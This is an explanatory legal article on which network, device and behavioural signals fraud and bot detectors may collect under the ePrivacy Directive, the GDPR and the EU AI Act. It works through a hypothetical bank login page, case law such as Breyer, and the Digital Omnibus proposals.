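# Behavioural and device-fingerprint features in fraud and bot detectors: limits under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

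## What fraud and bot detectors collect, and which EU laws apply

Fraud and bot detectors are trained models that estimate how likely it is that a program or a fraudster is behind a website visit, login or payment. Banks, shops, ticket sellers and social networks run them, mostly without users seeing them. The models use traces that every visit leaves, such as the network address, browser settings, and the rhythm of the mouse and keyboard. Some of these traces also distinguish one device from millions of others, or one typist from another, so European law limits which of them a website may use and how.

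Website operators need detectors because some automated traffic is harmful. *Balancing Security and Privacy* (Martínez Llamas, Vranckaert and colleagues, 2025) puts automated traffic at about half of all internet traffic. Much of it is harmless, like the programs that index pages for search engines, but some is used for credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen usernames and passwords on one login page after another. The paper describes an arms race in which operators first blocked addresses and limited the rate of requests, bot makers turned to proxy servers and imitations of human behaviour, and operators responded by gathering more data. This includes data about ordinary visitors, because an operator has to observe everyone to find the harmful bots.

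### One visit to a bank's login page

The fraud team at a hypothetical online bank is deciding which signals (raw observations) the login page should collect. It has ten candidates: the IP address, the User-Agent string, the TLS handshake fingerprint, counts of JavaScript prototype properties, the webdriver flag, a canvas hash, the font list, the mouse path, keystroke timings compared with earlier sessions, and motion-sensor readings.

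Collection starts before the customer sees anything. When the browser requests the page, the bank's server receives the IP address for its reply, the User-Agent string (the browser's self-reported name and version) and the parameters of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. The page then delivers a script that reads the webdriver flag, counts the properties of certain built-in browser objects, makes the browser draw a hidden image, and tests which fonts the device has. While the customer types, the script records mouse and key events. On a phone, it could also read the accelerometer and gyroscope. The script sends all of this data to the bank's server or directly to a vendor's.

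The server then computes features, which are the values the model receives. It can turn an IP address into the number of login attempts from that address in the past ten minutes, or into a yes or no for whether the address belongs to a data centre. It can turn a series of key events into the average time a key is held down, or into a number for how far the typing differs from the customer's usual rhythm. The same signal can therefore yield both a crude feature and a very revealing one, and the bank chooses which to use.

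The model has learned from past visits that the bank labelled honest or fraudulent. It combines the features into a score from 0 to 1, say 0.07. The bank sets the thresholds. Below 0.3 the customer gets in, between 0.3 and 0.8 the bank asks for a code from the customer's phone, and above 0.8 it blocks the login and alerts an analyst. If it blocks the real account holder, that is a false positive.

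### Network, device and behavioural signals

Detectors differ in method: some apply fixed rules, some compare traffic with a statistical baseline, others use machine learning. Martínez Llamas and colleagues sort them by their data instead, since the different methods rely on much the same inputs and the data determine the effect on privacy. With invented values, the bank's ten candidates look like this:

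| Signal | Family | What the data look like | What may give a bot or fraudster away |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Network | 203.0.113.24 | Hundreds of logins in a minute; a data-centre address |
| User-Agent string | Network | Text naming Firefox 140 on Windows | A default or slightly wrong string |
| TLS handshake fingerprint | Network | Encryption options in a particular order, shortened to a hash | An order that no ordinary browser uses |
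| Prototype property counts | Device | A few whole numbers, such as 312 | Numbers that do not fit the stated browser version |
| Webdriver flag | Device | True or false | "True" in a browser under program control |
| Canvas hash | Device | A string such as 9f2c…e1 | A value typical of server hardware, or new to this account |
| Font list | Device | Arial, Helvetica and so on | Fonts that do not fit the stated system |
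| Mouse path | Behavioural | Rows of time and screen position | Straight lines at even intervals |
| Keystroke timings, compared with earlier sessions | Behavioural | Hold times and pauses in milliseconds | Uniform timing, or a rhythm unlike the customer's |
| Motion-sensor readings | Behavioural | Acceleration and rotation, many times a second | A "phone" that never moves |

A server receives network signals whenever a device connects to it. These signals expose bots mainly through volume and origin, because a program can send requests faster than any person and its operator often routes it through data centres, proxies or virtual private networks. Detectors can also check the header that states the preferred language, which automated tools sometimes leave out or set to a language that does not fit the visitor's location. Martínez Llamas and colleagues review two studies that look for patterns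 across requests. Doran and Gokhale train a Markov chain on server logs to learn how the order of requests differs between people and robots, and Suchacka and Sobkow model visits to an online shop from totals such as pages viewed and session length. Such methods need several requests to find a pattern. IP addresses can also mislead, because everyone in an office or household may share one.

Device signals can work on the first request. A device fingerprint is a combination of browser, device or network attributes that can distinguish one device or browser from others. The canvas hash counts as a device signal because graphics hardware, drivers and fonts each slightly change how a device draws the same picture. Bot detectors often look for combinations that should not exist, such as a browser that claims to run on Windows but has the fonts of a Linux server. Even a browser that runs no JavaScript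 is suspicious. Martínez Llamas and colleagues group the TLS fingerprint with the fingerprints because it identifies software, but the table lists it with the network signals because it arrives over the network without any script.

Fingerprint rules catch only the cases that someone has already written down, and any update to a browser or encryption library can make them outdated. Vendors therefore keep their attribute lists secret so that bot makers cannot adjust to them. This is sensible, but it also prevents a bank's customers, and sometimes the bank, from seeing exactly what the vendor reads. The same data could later be used for tracking.

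Behavioural signals come from a person's movements. The industry calls them behavioural biometrics, although not all of them are "biometric data" in law. People move a cursor in irregular curves, pause, scroll at changing speeds and make typing errors, whereas simple bots move it in efficient lines and press keys at even intervals. These differences are only tendencies, and bot makers now imitate human irregularity. Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe a method by Wei and co-workers that turns mouse movements into images encoding position and speed, and trains an image-recognition network on them. Motion-sensor data is hard to classify because it shows how someone holds a phone, but Martínez Llamas and colleagues also list sensor data among the attributes used to fingerprint a device.

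### Three questions a detector can answer

A fraudster who types a stolen password by hand has human mouse movements and a genuine browser, so signals of automation will not reveal the fraud. The bank might still detect it because the account holder uses a different laptop and types differently. The bank therefore has to decide which of three things it wants to find out.

To judge whether a visit is automated, the bank can use the webdriver flag, the rate of requests and the straightness of the mouse path. It can assess all three within a single visit, without recognising the visitor.

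To test whether a browser is the one named in its User-Agent string, the bank compares the string with the TLS handshake, the property counts and perhaps the fonts. This requires a reference table of real browsers but no record of earlier visitors.

To check whether a user is the same person as before, the bank must keep something from past sessions and compare it with the current one. It can check the person directly using keystroke timings, or indirectly by using a canvas hash and font list to recognise the device.

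The legal answer often depends on which of the three questions the bank is asking. If the bank records a mouse path, computes how straight it is, and deletes the coordinates a second later, it has learned something about the visit. If it instead stores the same path as a pattern for the account and matches the next visit against it, it is recognising an individual, and the data may legally count as biometric data, which covers only data that allow or confirm unique identification. The question also affects which data count as necessary. A complete font list may help to recognise a device, but it adds little when the webdriver flag is already set to "true".

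Operators can easily cross this boundary by accident. Martínez Llamas and colleagues warn that individual traits in typing or mouse movement can work as a fingerprint across sessions and websites, regardless of why the operator first collected them. A bank that keeps raw event logs to improve its model could use them to recognise people, even if its current model detects only automation.

### Which law governs which act

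Three EU laws bear on the login page, and each attaches to a different act.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the terminal equipment rule, requires consent to store or read information on a user's device, with two exceptions. It applies whether or not the information is personal data. Because the rule is part of a directive, each member state has written it into national law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which here includes collecting the data, computing features, comparing sessions, storing scores and training the model. Each of these operations needs a legal basis and must follow principles such as data minimisation, which requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

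The AI Act governs the system, and its duties depend largely on what the system is for. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in classes that the Act lists.

The laws apply together. When the bank's script collects a canvas hash, the ePrivacy Directive covers the collection. The GDPR covers storing and matching the hash if it relates to an identifiable person, and the AI Act may cover the model that uses it. Permission under one law is not permission under another. For instance, a bank that lawfully reads a font list without consent still has to justify keeping it for a year.

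### When a signal is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Someone is identifiable if others can identify them directly or indirectly, for example through an online identifier. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, this test should consider all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, such as singling out. A website can single out one person from a group without learning their name.

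The leading judgment on whether IP addresses held by websites are personal data is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided under the GDPR's predecessor, Directive 95/46. German federal websites logged the page requested, search terms, time and IP address of each visit in order to prevent attacks and prosecute attackers. Patrick Breyer sued to stop them from keeping the IP address. The address was dynamic, meaning that the internet provider replaced it at each new connection, so only the provider could tell which subscriber had used it. German scholars disagreed over when such an address was personal data. Under an "objective" view, it was personal data because somebody could identify the subscriber, while under a "relative" view, it was personal data for the provider but not for a website that lacked the provider's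 records.

The CJEU relied on the directive's wording, which covered identifying someone "indirectly" and using means available to the controller or "any other person". The IP address therefore need not identify the visitor by itself, and one organisation need not hold all the information. But combining the information must be a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. It is not if the law prohibits identification, or if identification would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice. German law did not let providers pass subscriber details directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, though, the operator could apparently turn to the competent authority, which could obtain the details and start criminal proceedings. The Court left the German courts to verify this. It held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that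 has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information.

The result is relative, since it concerns that operator, but it takes a broad view of what counts as the operator's means. It is also awkward for security teams, because they usually log addresses to prepare for attacks, and the legal channel that made Breyer's address personal data is available when there is an attack.

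The CJEU ruled partly in Germany's favour on the other point in the case. Most German commentators read national law as requiring websites to delete such data after the visit unless they needed them for billing. The CJEU held that a member state may not rule out in advance any weighing of a website's continued operation against the visitor's rights, and accepted that the operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping the site running. It did not declare the logging lawful. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the national court decides the dispute, but the CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

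*Breyer* does not settle whether a fingerprint that isolates one browser, but offers no route to a name, is personal data, because the old directive's preamble did not mention singling out. The status of pseudonymised data is also uncertain. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that such data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people behind them. In its *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026), the German government called it crucial to write that reasoning into the GDPR.

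Once a customer enters a username, the bank can tie all ten signals to a named account holder, so all ten are personal data, even a webdriver flag that reveals almost nothing alone. The German appeal court in *Breyer* had already accepted this for visitors who disclosed their identity during a visit. For people who leave without logging in, the IP address is personal data if the bank has a legal means of identifying them through their internet provider, as in *Breyer*, and a canvas hash with a font list may single out a device. A property count kept by itself would identify nobody, but server logs rarely store it that way. The bank also cannot exempt bots, because it does not know which visits are automated until it has processed the data.

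Responsibility depends on whether a company is a controller or a processor. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is a controller. A vendor that scores logins only on the bank's instructions is its processor. If the vendor pools fingerprints from many clients to build its own fraud database, it is deciding on a purpose and becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

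### Where the law stands in December 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending all three laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI Act amendments from the rest and fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July. Most of the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

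The preamble of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national supervision. The regulation also changes the law to let providers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class process special-category data, such as health data, to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A bank with a detector outside that class could invoke this to test whether the detector flags customers with a tremor more often than others, if it met those conditions.

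The data half, which would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, is still a proposal. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data, but in March France and Poland approved of dropping that change (France, Poland and Romania, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). The Council's position keeps the current wording of the definition. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it also keeps the existing ePrivacy rules but adds to the list of purposes that need no consent. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

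*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new Article 25a that would bring back part of the Commission's idea. It would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. Processors would still be subject to the GDPR, so a vendor scoring logins for the bank would not avoid it by receiving coded customer numbers.

Parliament has not yet settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy parts for its *Ranking* of members' proposals. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps still far apart in early October. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the news site netzpolitik.org's running file on the package, carried an article that still treated the GDPR changes as planned. Parliament,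 Council and Commission would negotiate after Parliament's vote. Cornelißen notes that member states would then have 24 months under the Council's text to write the new ePrivacy exceptions into national law. The bank may therefore have to design its login page around the present Article 5(3) until 2029 or later.

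## When reading a signal from a device needs consent

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent for storing information on a user's device or accessing information "already stored" there. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication over a network and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. For each signal, the bank can check in turn whether it comes from the user's terminal equipment, whether obtaining it involves storage or access, and whether an exception applies.

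### Terminal equipment, storage and access

Terminal equipment is equipment connected, directly or indirectly, to a public network in order to send, process or receive information. The customer's laptop and phone qualify, even if an employer owns them. Data that exist only in the bank's own systems do not come from terminal equipment, so the rule does not apply when the bank counts the wrong passwords entered for an account.

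The second step is harder, because a detector mostly reads information and may store nothing. The main early guidance is *Opinion 9/2014 on the application of Directive 2002/58/EC to device fingerprinting* (2014) from the Article 29 Working Party, which was the EU's advisory group of data protection authorities. The Working Party concluded that fingerprinting falls under Article 5(3) whenever it involves storing or reading information on the device. This includes reading information that someone else put there. For example, an app needs consent to upload a phone's contact list, even though the user typed in the contacts, and software needs consent to read a fixed hardware address set by the manufacturer.

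The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, expanded on this opinion in its Guidelines 2/2023 (EDPB, 2024). The Board starts from the directive's aim of protecting a user's device as part of the user's private sphere. It considers that an organisation gains access when it actively takes steps to obtain information from the device, such as sending a script that tells the browser to return data. It also treats information as stored however briefly it stays in working memory, including information that sensors and running programs produce on the device. A canvas hash therefore counts as stored information, even though it did not exist until the script ran.

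Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) found much of the EDPB's guidance unsurprising but called its reading of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide, with possible unintended consequences. The final version of October 2024 changed little. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a bank could argue that a mouse movement it observes live was never "already stored". The directive's wording gives that argument some support, but it contradicts the authorities' common position.

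The IP address, request headers and encryption parameters reach the server without a script. The EDPB's reasoning suggests that merely receiving them is not access, because the server has taken no active step to obtain them. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that some elements of a fingerprint may involve no storage or access, but this is difficult to reconcile with its statement that information "exposed by that device" falls within the rule.

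According to the EDPB, Article 5(3) can apply to an IP address that originates from the user's terminal equipment. A fixed address that belongs to a home router may meet this condition, as may an IPv6 address, which the device partly determines. An address that an internet provider shares among many subscribers does not. An operator that cannot rule out that an address comes from the user's equipment should assume that Article 5(3) applies. A website needs an address to reply to a visitor, so the transmission exception covers that use. The exception does not obviously cover fraud scoring, because it is limited to the sole purpose of transmission.

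### Which of the ten signals the bank reads

The bank needs a script to read the prototype property counts, webdriver flag, canvas hash, font list and motion-sensor readings, and Article 5(3) applies to all five. It applies even to the webdriver flag because it sets no minimum amount of information. Mouse paths and keystroke timings also come through a script. The EDPB interprets the rule as covering them, though some doubt remains over whether they were "already stored". The bank receives the User-Agent string and TLS handshake fingerprint without asking for them, and they probably fall outside the rule. Of the ten signals, the IP address is the one the rule is least certain to cover or exclude.

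Whether Article 5(3) applies can depend on how the signal is collected. The browser sends a User-Agent string in the request header by default, but a script that reads the same text from the browser is accessing the device. A server can also ask the browser to include more detail about its version and hardware in later requests, and this too is an instruction to the device. To stay outside Article 5(3), the bank should use only what the browser sends by default.

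According to the Article 29 Working Party, a fingerprint that requires access to the device needs consent or an exception even if some of its elements do not. The bank therefore still needs consent or an exception if it combines a canvas hash with nine passive values.

### What "strictly necessary" covers

The exception for requested services matters most to the bank. The Working Party first explained it in Opinion 4/2012, on cookies, where it judged necessity from the user's point of view, not the provider's. An online shop may store the contents of a basket without consent because the customer has asked to buy them.

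Security can qualify too. The Article 29 Working Party recalled in 2014 that the earlier opinion exempted cookies set specifically to make a requested service more secure, for example by detecting repeated failed logins. The opinion did not exempt cookies that protect websites or third-party services the user has not requested. The Working Party extended both points to fingerprints and worked through several scenarios, two of which closely resemble the bank's login page.

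In the access-control scenario, a service uses a device fingerprint to link an account to a particular device, making the device a second factor alongside the password. The example is a music subscription that works only on a limited number of devices and runs fewer checks on a device it has seen before. The Working Party did not consider the fingerprint strictly necessary for anything the user had explicitly requested, so the service needs consent. The Working Party suggested that operators consider other methods, such as a one-time password or a confirmation by email.

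The other scenario is "user centric security". An operator may use a fingerprint without consent for the same security purposes for which the 2012 opinion exempted cookies. The operator may not use the data for anything else and must have technical and organisational safeguards against reuse, including for fingerprints stored in server security logs.

The line between these scenarios is not obvious. A customer whose password has been stolen benefits at least as much when the bank notices an unfamiliar laptop as when it notices ten failed attempts. The most plausible distinction is that the bank can send a code to the customer's phone instead of recognising the device. A permanent record of the device makes login more convenient, but login can work without it.

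On this reading, the webdriver flag and property counts are the most likely to qualify for the exception, if the bank reads them at login to detect automated attempts and then discards them. The mouse path is less likely to qualify, because the bank would first have to show that simpler checks miss too many bots. The bank should plan to ask for consent if it uses a canvas hash or font list to recognise a returning device, or compares keystroke timings with earlier sessions, because both uses resemble the access-control scenario. Motion-sensor readings are unlikely to qualify, since customers on desktop computers log in without them.

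Consent can work for recognising devices. Customers who agree can skip the code on a familiar laptop. Anyone who declines must enter a code each time, so a fraudster cannot avoid it by refusing consent. Consent is less useful for detecting bots, because a bot's operator can program it to refuse. The bank therefore needs the exception to the consent requirement more for automation checks than for device recognition.

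### Security for the user or for the operator

Credential stuffing threatens both customers and the bank, so a check against it on the login page fits the Working Party's idea of user-centric security. Other attacks mainly harm the bank, such as competitors using a program to copy its interest rates or fraudsters opening false accounts to collect a welcome bonus.

The bank can argue that these attacks also affect users, because nobody can log in if automated traffic overloads the server, and customers eventually pay for fraud through fees. This argument is stronger where an attack would make the requested service unavailable than where it would only cost the operator money. Almost any commercial measure helps customers indirectly, so the test would exclude very little if indirect benefit were enough. For example, someone reading about mortgages has requested the page, but has not requested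 protection of the bank's marketing budget.

The bank can strengthen its case by starting the script only when a customer begins to log in, because the script then supports a service that the customer has clearly requested. If the script runs on every public page, it collects the same data from people who are only looking up a branch's opening hours.

The Article 29 Working Party exempts a fingerprint used for several purposes from consent only if each purpose would be exempt on its own. It found that visitor statistics need consent even when a website compiles them only for itself, so a canvas hash used for both the detector and the bank's visitor statistics loses the exemption. Using login data to retrain the bank's own detector is arguably part of the same security purpose. A vendor's use of the data to protect its other clients is harder to defend, because the customer has not requested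 those clients' services.

### How regulators have treated security tools

In French practice, reuse can determine whether consent is needed. The 2020 cookie guidelines from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, list trackers that secure a login, for example by limiting automated access attempts, among those generally exempt from consent. A detector on a bank's login page seems to fit this description well.

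In March 2023 the CNIL fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000 for several breaches, one of which concerned Google reCAPTCHA, a widely used tool for telling people from bots. When customers created an account or logged in, the tool collected information about their hardware and software and sent it to Google for analysis. Cityscoot argued that it used the tool for security, but the CNIL found that securing the login was not the tool's only purpose and that the company needed consent. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the payment company NS Cards France €105,000, also for several breaches, including using reCAPTCHA without consent.

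Austria's Federal Administrative Court also ruled against reCAPTCHA in September 2024. It held that the website in the case did not need the tool to function, so the operator could not use it without consent. This test is stricter than the one in the French cases because it depends on whether the website needs the tool, not only on what Google does with the data. All these decisions concern reCAPTCHA as Google offered it at the time. A detector that runs on the bank's own servers, or whose vendor is allowed to use the data only for the bank, would avoid the problem in the French cases but might still fail the Austrian test.

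The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the British version of the rule, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. It lists preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the requested service as an example of what can be strictly necessary. A British bank therefore no longer has to argue that fraud prevention can fall within the exception, but it still has to show that the particular signal is strictly necessary. The change does not apply to customers in the EU, where the directive does not mention fraud.

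### Why a legitimate interest is not enough

Fraud teams often rely on legitimate interest, the GDPR legal basis for processing that an organisation needs for its own interests, provided the person's rights do not override those interests. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no such basis. It requires consent unless one of two exceptions applies, so a bank cannot read a device's font list merely because it has a strong interest in stopping fraud.

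The Article 29 Working Party treated consent to read information from a device as separate from consent as a legal basis for processing personal data. An operator may ask for both in one request if users clearly understand what they are agreeing to. If an exception covers the reading, a bank needs no consent at that stage and can then consider legitimate interest as the legal basis for the scoring, which requires a balancing test. If no exception applies and the customer has refused, the bank cannot lawfully obtain the signal, so it never reaches the balancing test.

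Using a signal to train a model does not change whether reading it from a device needs consent. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text that the Council Presidency circulated on 21 May 2026, would confirm that developing an AI system can be a legitimate interest. It excludes cases in which another EU or national law explicitly requires consent, as Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive does.

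### The security exception in the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus, still under negotiation, would give security its own exception for the first time. The European Commission proposed putting it in a new Article 88a of the GDPR. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would move the rule on device access into the GDPR where access involves the personal data of a natural person. The Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, instead deletes Article 88a and lists six purposes in a rewritten Article 5(3), according to *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (Rijo, 2026).

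| | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Article 88a GDPR for personal data; Article 5(3) for the rest | Article 5(3) | Article 5(3) |
| Threshold | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary" | "Solely related to and strictly necessary for" |
| Security purpose | Maintaining or restoring the security of a requested service, or of the device used for it | Maintaining or restoring the security of the service's interface or the device, including "prevention of fraud" | Technical security, in Rijo's summary |
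| Later processing | Lawful as far as the listed purpose requires it | Lawful for the same purpose | Lawful for the same purpose |

The Commission's version would help the bank because "necessary" is a lower threshold than "strictly necessary". The clause would also make both the reading and the later processing lawful, so the bank could score a login under the same provision. But it covers only a service "provided by the controller", which would not suit a vendor that builds a fraud database for its own purposes. And because the rules would be split between two laws, on pages without a login the bank would have to decide whether a property count leads to personal data before it knew which law applied.

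The May draft has the most useful wording for a fraud team because it names fraud prevention without specifying that the victim must be the user. A bank could therefore argue that it covers fraud against the bank itself, which the Working Party's opinions leave in doubt. However, the draft's preamble would allow security measures without consent only to the extent that "security updates" are strictly necessary, are separately packaged and do not change how the device's software works. Users would have to receive notice before each update and be able to turn off automatic installation. These conditions make sense for a software patch but not for a detector, which installs no update and would be of little use if a fraudster could switch it off.

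The October mandate sets a stricter general test. Rijo points out that a reading must relate solely to a listed purpose and be strictly necessary for it, and that later processing must serve the same purpose. A script that gathers data for both fraud detection and marketing would fail this test. It is unclear whether the term "technical security" covers fraud, and the bank should not count on the May wording reaching the final law. Even an express fraud exception would not automatically cover all ten signals, because the bank would have to justify each one as strictly necessary.

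Outside the list, the mandate would require consent or a basis in EU or national law. Banks may try to rely on payment law, which requires them to monitor transactions for fraud, but that duty does not necessarily authorise them to read a device's font list. Whether it does would depend largely on how specific the law is.

Under the mandate, a site would have to wait at least four months after a customer refuses before asking again, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The bank could not repeat its device-recognition request at every login until the customer agreed. The Commission had proposed a six-month wait.

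### The dispute over a wider exception

Civil society groups fear that a security exception would be used for tracking. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), an association of digital rights groups, wants a single rule that applies whether or not the information is personal data. This would stop unwanted access before it happens and avoid disputes over which law applies. The Council has since taken the same approach. EDRi also wants to ban persistent identifiers and fingerprinting under the exceptions for security and audience measurement, keep retention short and explicitly prohibit reuse.

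The effect of such a ban on the bank would depend on how the ban defined fingerprinting. The Article 29 Working Party's broad definition includes information used to single out, link or infer a user, browser or device over time. Canvas hashes and font lists kept to recognise a device would clearly meet this definition. Property counts that the bank compares once with a table of known browsers might not, since the bank does not use them to track the device between visits. A ban that exempted such one-time comparisons would still allow some detection of automation, but a ban on every reading of browser characteristics would also rule out some of the least revealing checks.

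Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at EDRi, argues in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* that the package weakens fundamental safeguards in the name of simplification. She notes that the changes matter directly to payment companies because they rely heavily on fraud analytics and behavioural modelling.

Industry's main proposal goes further than a fraud exception. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that a separate, consent-based regime with a growing list of exceptions would repeat the failures of earlier reforms. It wants all processing involving terminal equipment to come under the GDPR's legal bases. A bank could then rely on legitimate interest for reading a signal as well as for scoring it. This would be simpler for fraud teams, but it would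 also let every other website decide for itself whether its interests justify reading a device, even when that interest is advertising.

An explicit fraud exception is a narrower answer to the same problem. It would spare the bank from asking suspected bots for permission and end the argument over whether "security" includes financial fraud. Some member states are open to new exceptions. Czechia, for example, described itself as generally supportive in replies that the Council of the EU collected. However, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warns that, without institutional reform, the authorities that read the GDPR expansively would read the new exemptions narrowly. The CNIL's decisions give that warning some support, since it found against reCAPTCHA even though its own guidelines exempt login security. They also suggest that a bank can reduce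 this risk by using the data from a security check for nothing else.

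## When behavioural data count as biometric data

Even if the bank has permission to read keystroke timings from a device, it may still be barred from using them. If the timings are special-category data, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing them unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. Behavioural data can fall into this category if they are biometric data used to identify someone, or if they reveal something sensitive, such as an illness.

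### The definition in Article 4(14)

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that meet three conditions: they result from specific technical processing, they relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and they allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Its examples are facial images and fingerprint data.

Personal data is biometric under the GDPR only if it results from specific technical processing. Under Recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. By analogy, a log of key events is not yet biometric data, but a profile computed from it may be, for example one that includes the customer's usual delay between "t" and "h".

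The characteristic must also belong to a person. Typing and mouse movement meet this condition. The IP address, User-Agent string, TLS handshake fingerprint, property counts, webdriver flag, canvas hash and font list describe a connection, a browser or a machine, so they are not biometric data, even when they single someone out. Motion-sensor readings meet the condition when the bank uses them to measure how someone holds a phone, but not when it uses them only to recognise the phone.

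Finally, the data must allow or confirm unique identification. The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy for this. An average key hold time of 95 milliseconds fits thousands of customers, while a profile of typing times for several hundred letter pairs may fit only one. Martínez Llamas and colleagues do not make this distinction and count mouse patterns and keystrokes as biometric data in general, along with gait and facial patterns. On a narrower reading, a single number for the straightness of a mouse path is not biometric data. The two readings usually lead to the same result under Article 9, because that article covers biometric data only when it is processed to uniquely identify a person.

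### The purpose condition in Article 9

Article 9(1) of the GDPR covers biometric data only when an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". It applies even if the organisation also processes the data for other purposes. Martínez Llamas and colleagues write "the sole purpose", but the word "sole" is not in Article 9(1). If it were, a bank could escape Article 9 by also using the same profile for bot detection.

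The same typing or mouse data can therefore fall inside or outside Article 9, depending on what the bank compares them with:

| Use | What the bank compares | Within Article 9 as biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a person from a bot | One session with typical human and automated sessions | No |
| Confirming the account holder | One session with that customer's stored profile | Disputed, but probably yes |
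| Recognising a known fraudster across accounts | Every session with the stored profiles of fraudsters | Yes |
| Sorting users into groups | One session with the typical values of each group | No |

Martínez Llamas and colleagues conclude that the GDPR in principle allows a website to analyse mouse and typing patterns without consent to detect bots, if the analysis is necessary for network security and does not identify particular users. The separate consent rule for reading information from a device still applies. If the fraud team later uses stored mouse paths to find accounts run by the same person, that use falls under Article 9 of the GDPR.

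To recognise a fraudster, the bank would keep a typing profile of someone who emptied an account and compare every later login with it. This search falls under Article 9 of the GDPR even if the bank never learns the fraudster's name, because the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance treat detecting that the same person has returned as unique identification. The bank also has to turn each innocent customer's typing into a comparable profile before it can rule them out. The fraudster's profile may also count as data about criminal offences, which Article 10 of the GDPR restricts.

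The video guidelines do not, however, apply Article 9 to systems that only distinguish categories of people, such as a shop screen that adapts its advertising to the viewer's age and gender. A bank that separates touchscreen typists from keyboard typists is in a similar position. But if one of its groups is "customers with a tremor", the data concern health, and Article 9 applies for that reason.

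### Whether confirming an identity counts as identifying it

The bank's keystroke comparison is a form of verification. Someone claims to be the account holder by entering a username, and the bank compares their typing with the profile for that account. In identification, a system searches many profiles to find out who someone is. Lawyers disagree over whether Article 9 covers both.

Martínez Llamas and colleagues write that identification must be distinguished from authentication and verification, which would leave the keystroke comparison outside Article 9. The wording gives them some support, because Article 4(14) refers to data that "allow or confirm" identification, while Article 9(1) mentions only identifying. The legislator could have repeated "confirm" in Article 9(1) if it had wanted to include confirmation.

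The opposing argument is that the bank can confirm an identity only by using traits that distinguish one person from everyone else, which is what unique identification means. Recital 51, which explains the special protection of sensitive data, mentions authentication alongside identification. The EDPB has also adopted this view in guidelines on facial recognition by the police, but the argument does not depend on the use of faces or on the law enforcement setting.

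Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has held both positions. According to Taylor Wessing's *Spanish supervisory authority's approach to biometrics*, it long held that biometric data were not special-category data by nature, and decided which data were by distinguishing identification from verification. It changed its position in a report published in January 2023. The AEPD therefore once supported the reading that Martínez Llamas and colleagues adopt, but a bank can no longer rely on that reading in Spain.

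Banks sometimes cite a 2021 letter from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, as approval of behavioural biometrics, but they should not read it as placing verification outside Article 9. According to UK Finance's *Behavioural Biometrics & GDPR*, British card issuers were adopting behavioural biometrics as a second factor beside one-time passcodes, with the endorsement of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the trade body wrote to the ICO about a GDPR concern. PaymentsJournal's *ICO Green Lights Behavioral Biometrics for PSD2 SCA* (2021) reported the reply as an announcement that behavioural biometrics are an acceptable second factor under payment law. But the ICO can advise only on data protection, and payment law is a matter for the FCA. The ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024) uses the term "biometric recognition" for both identification and verification and treats the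 data involved as special-category data under Article 9.

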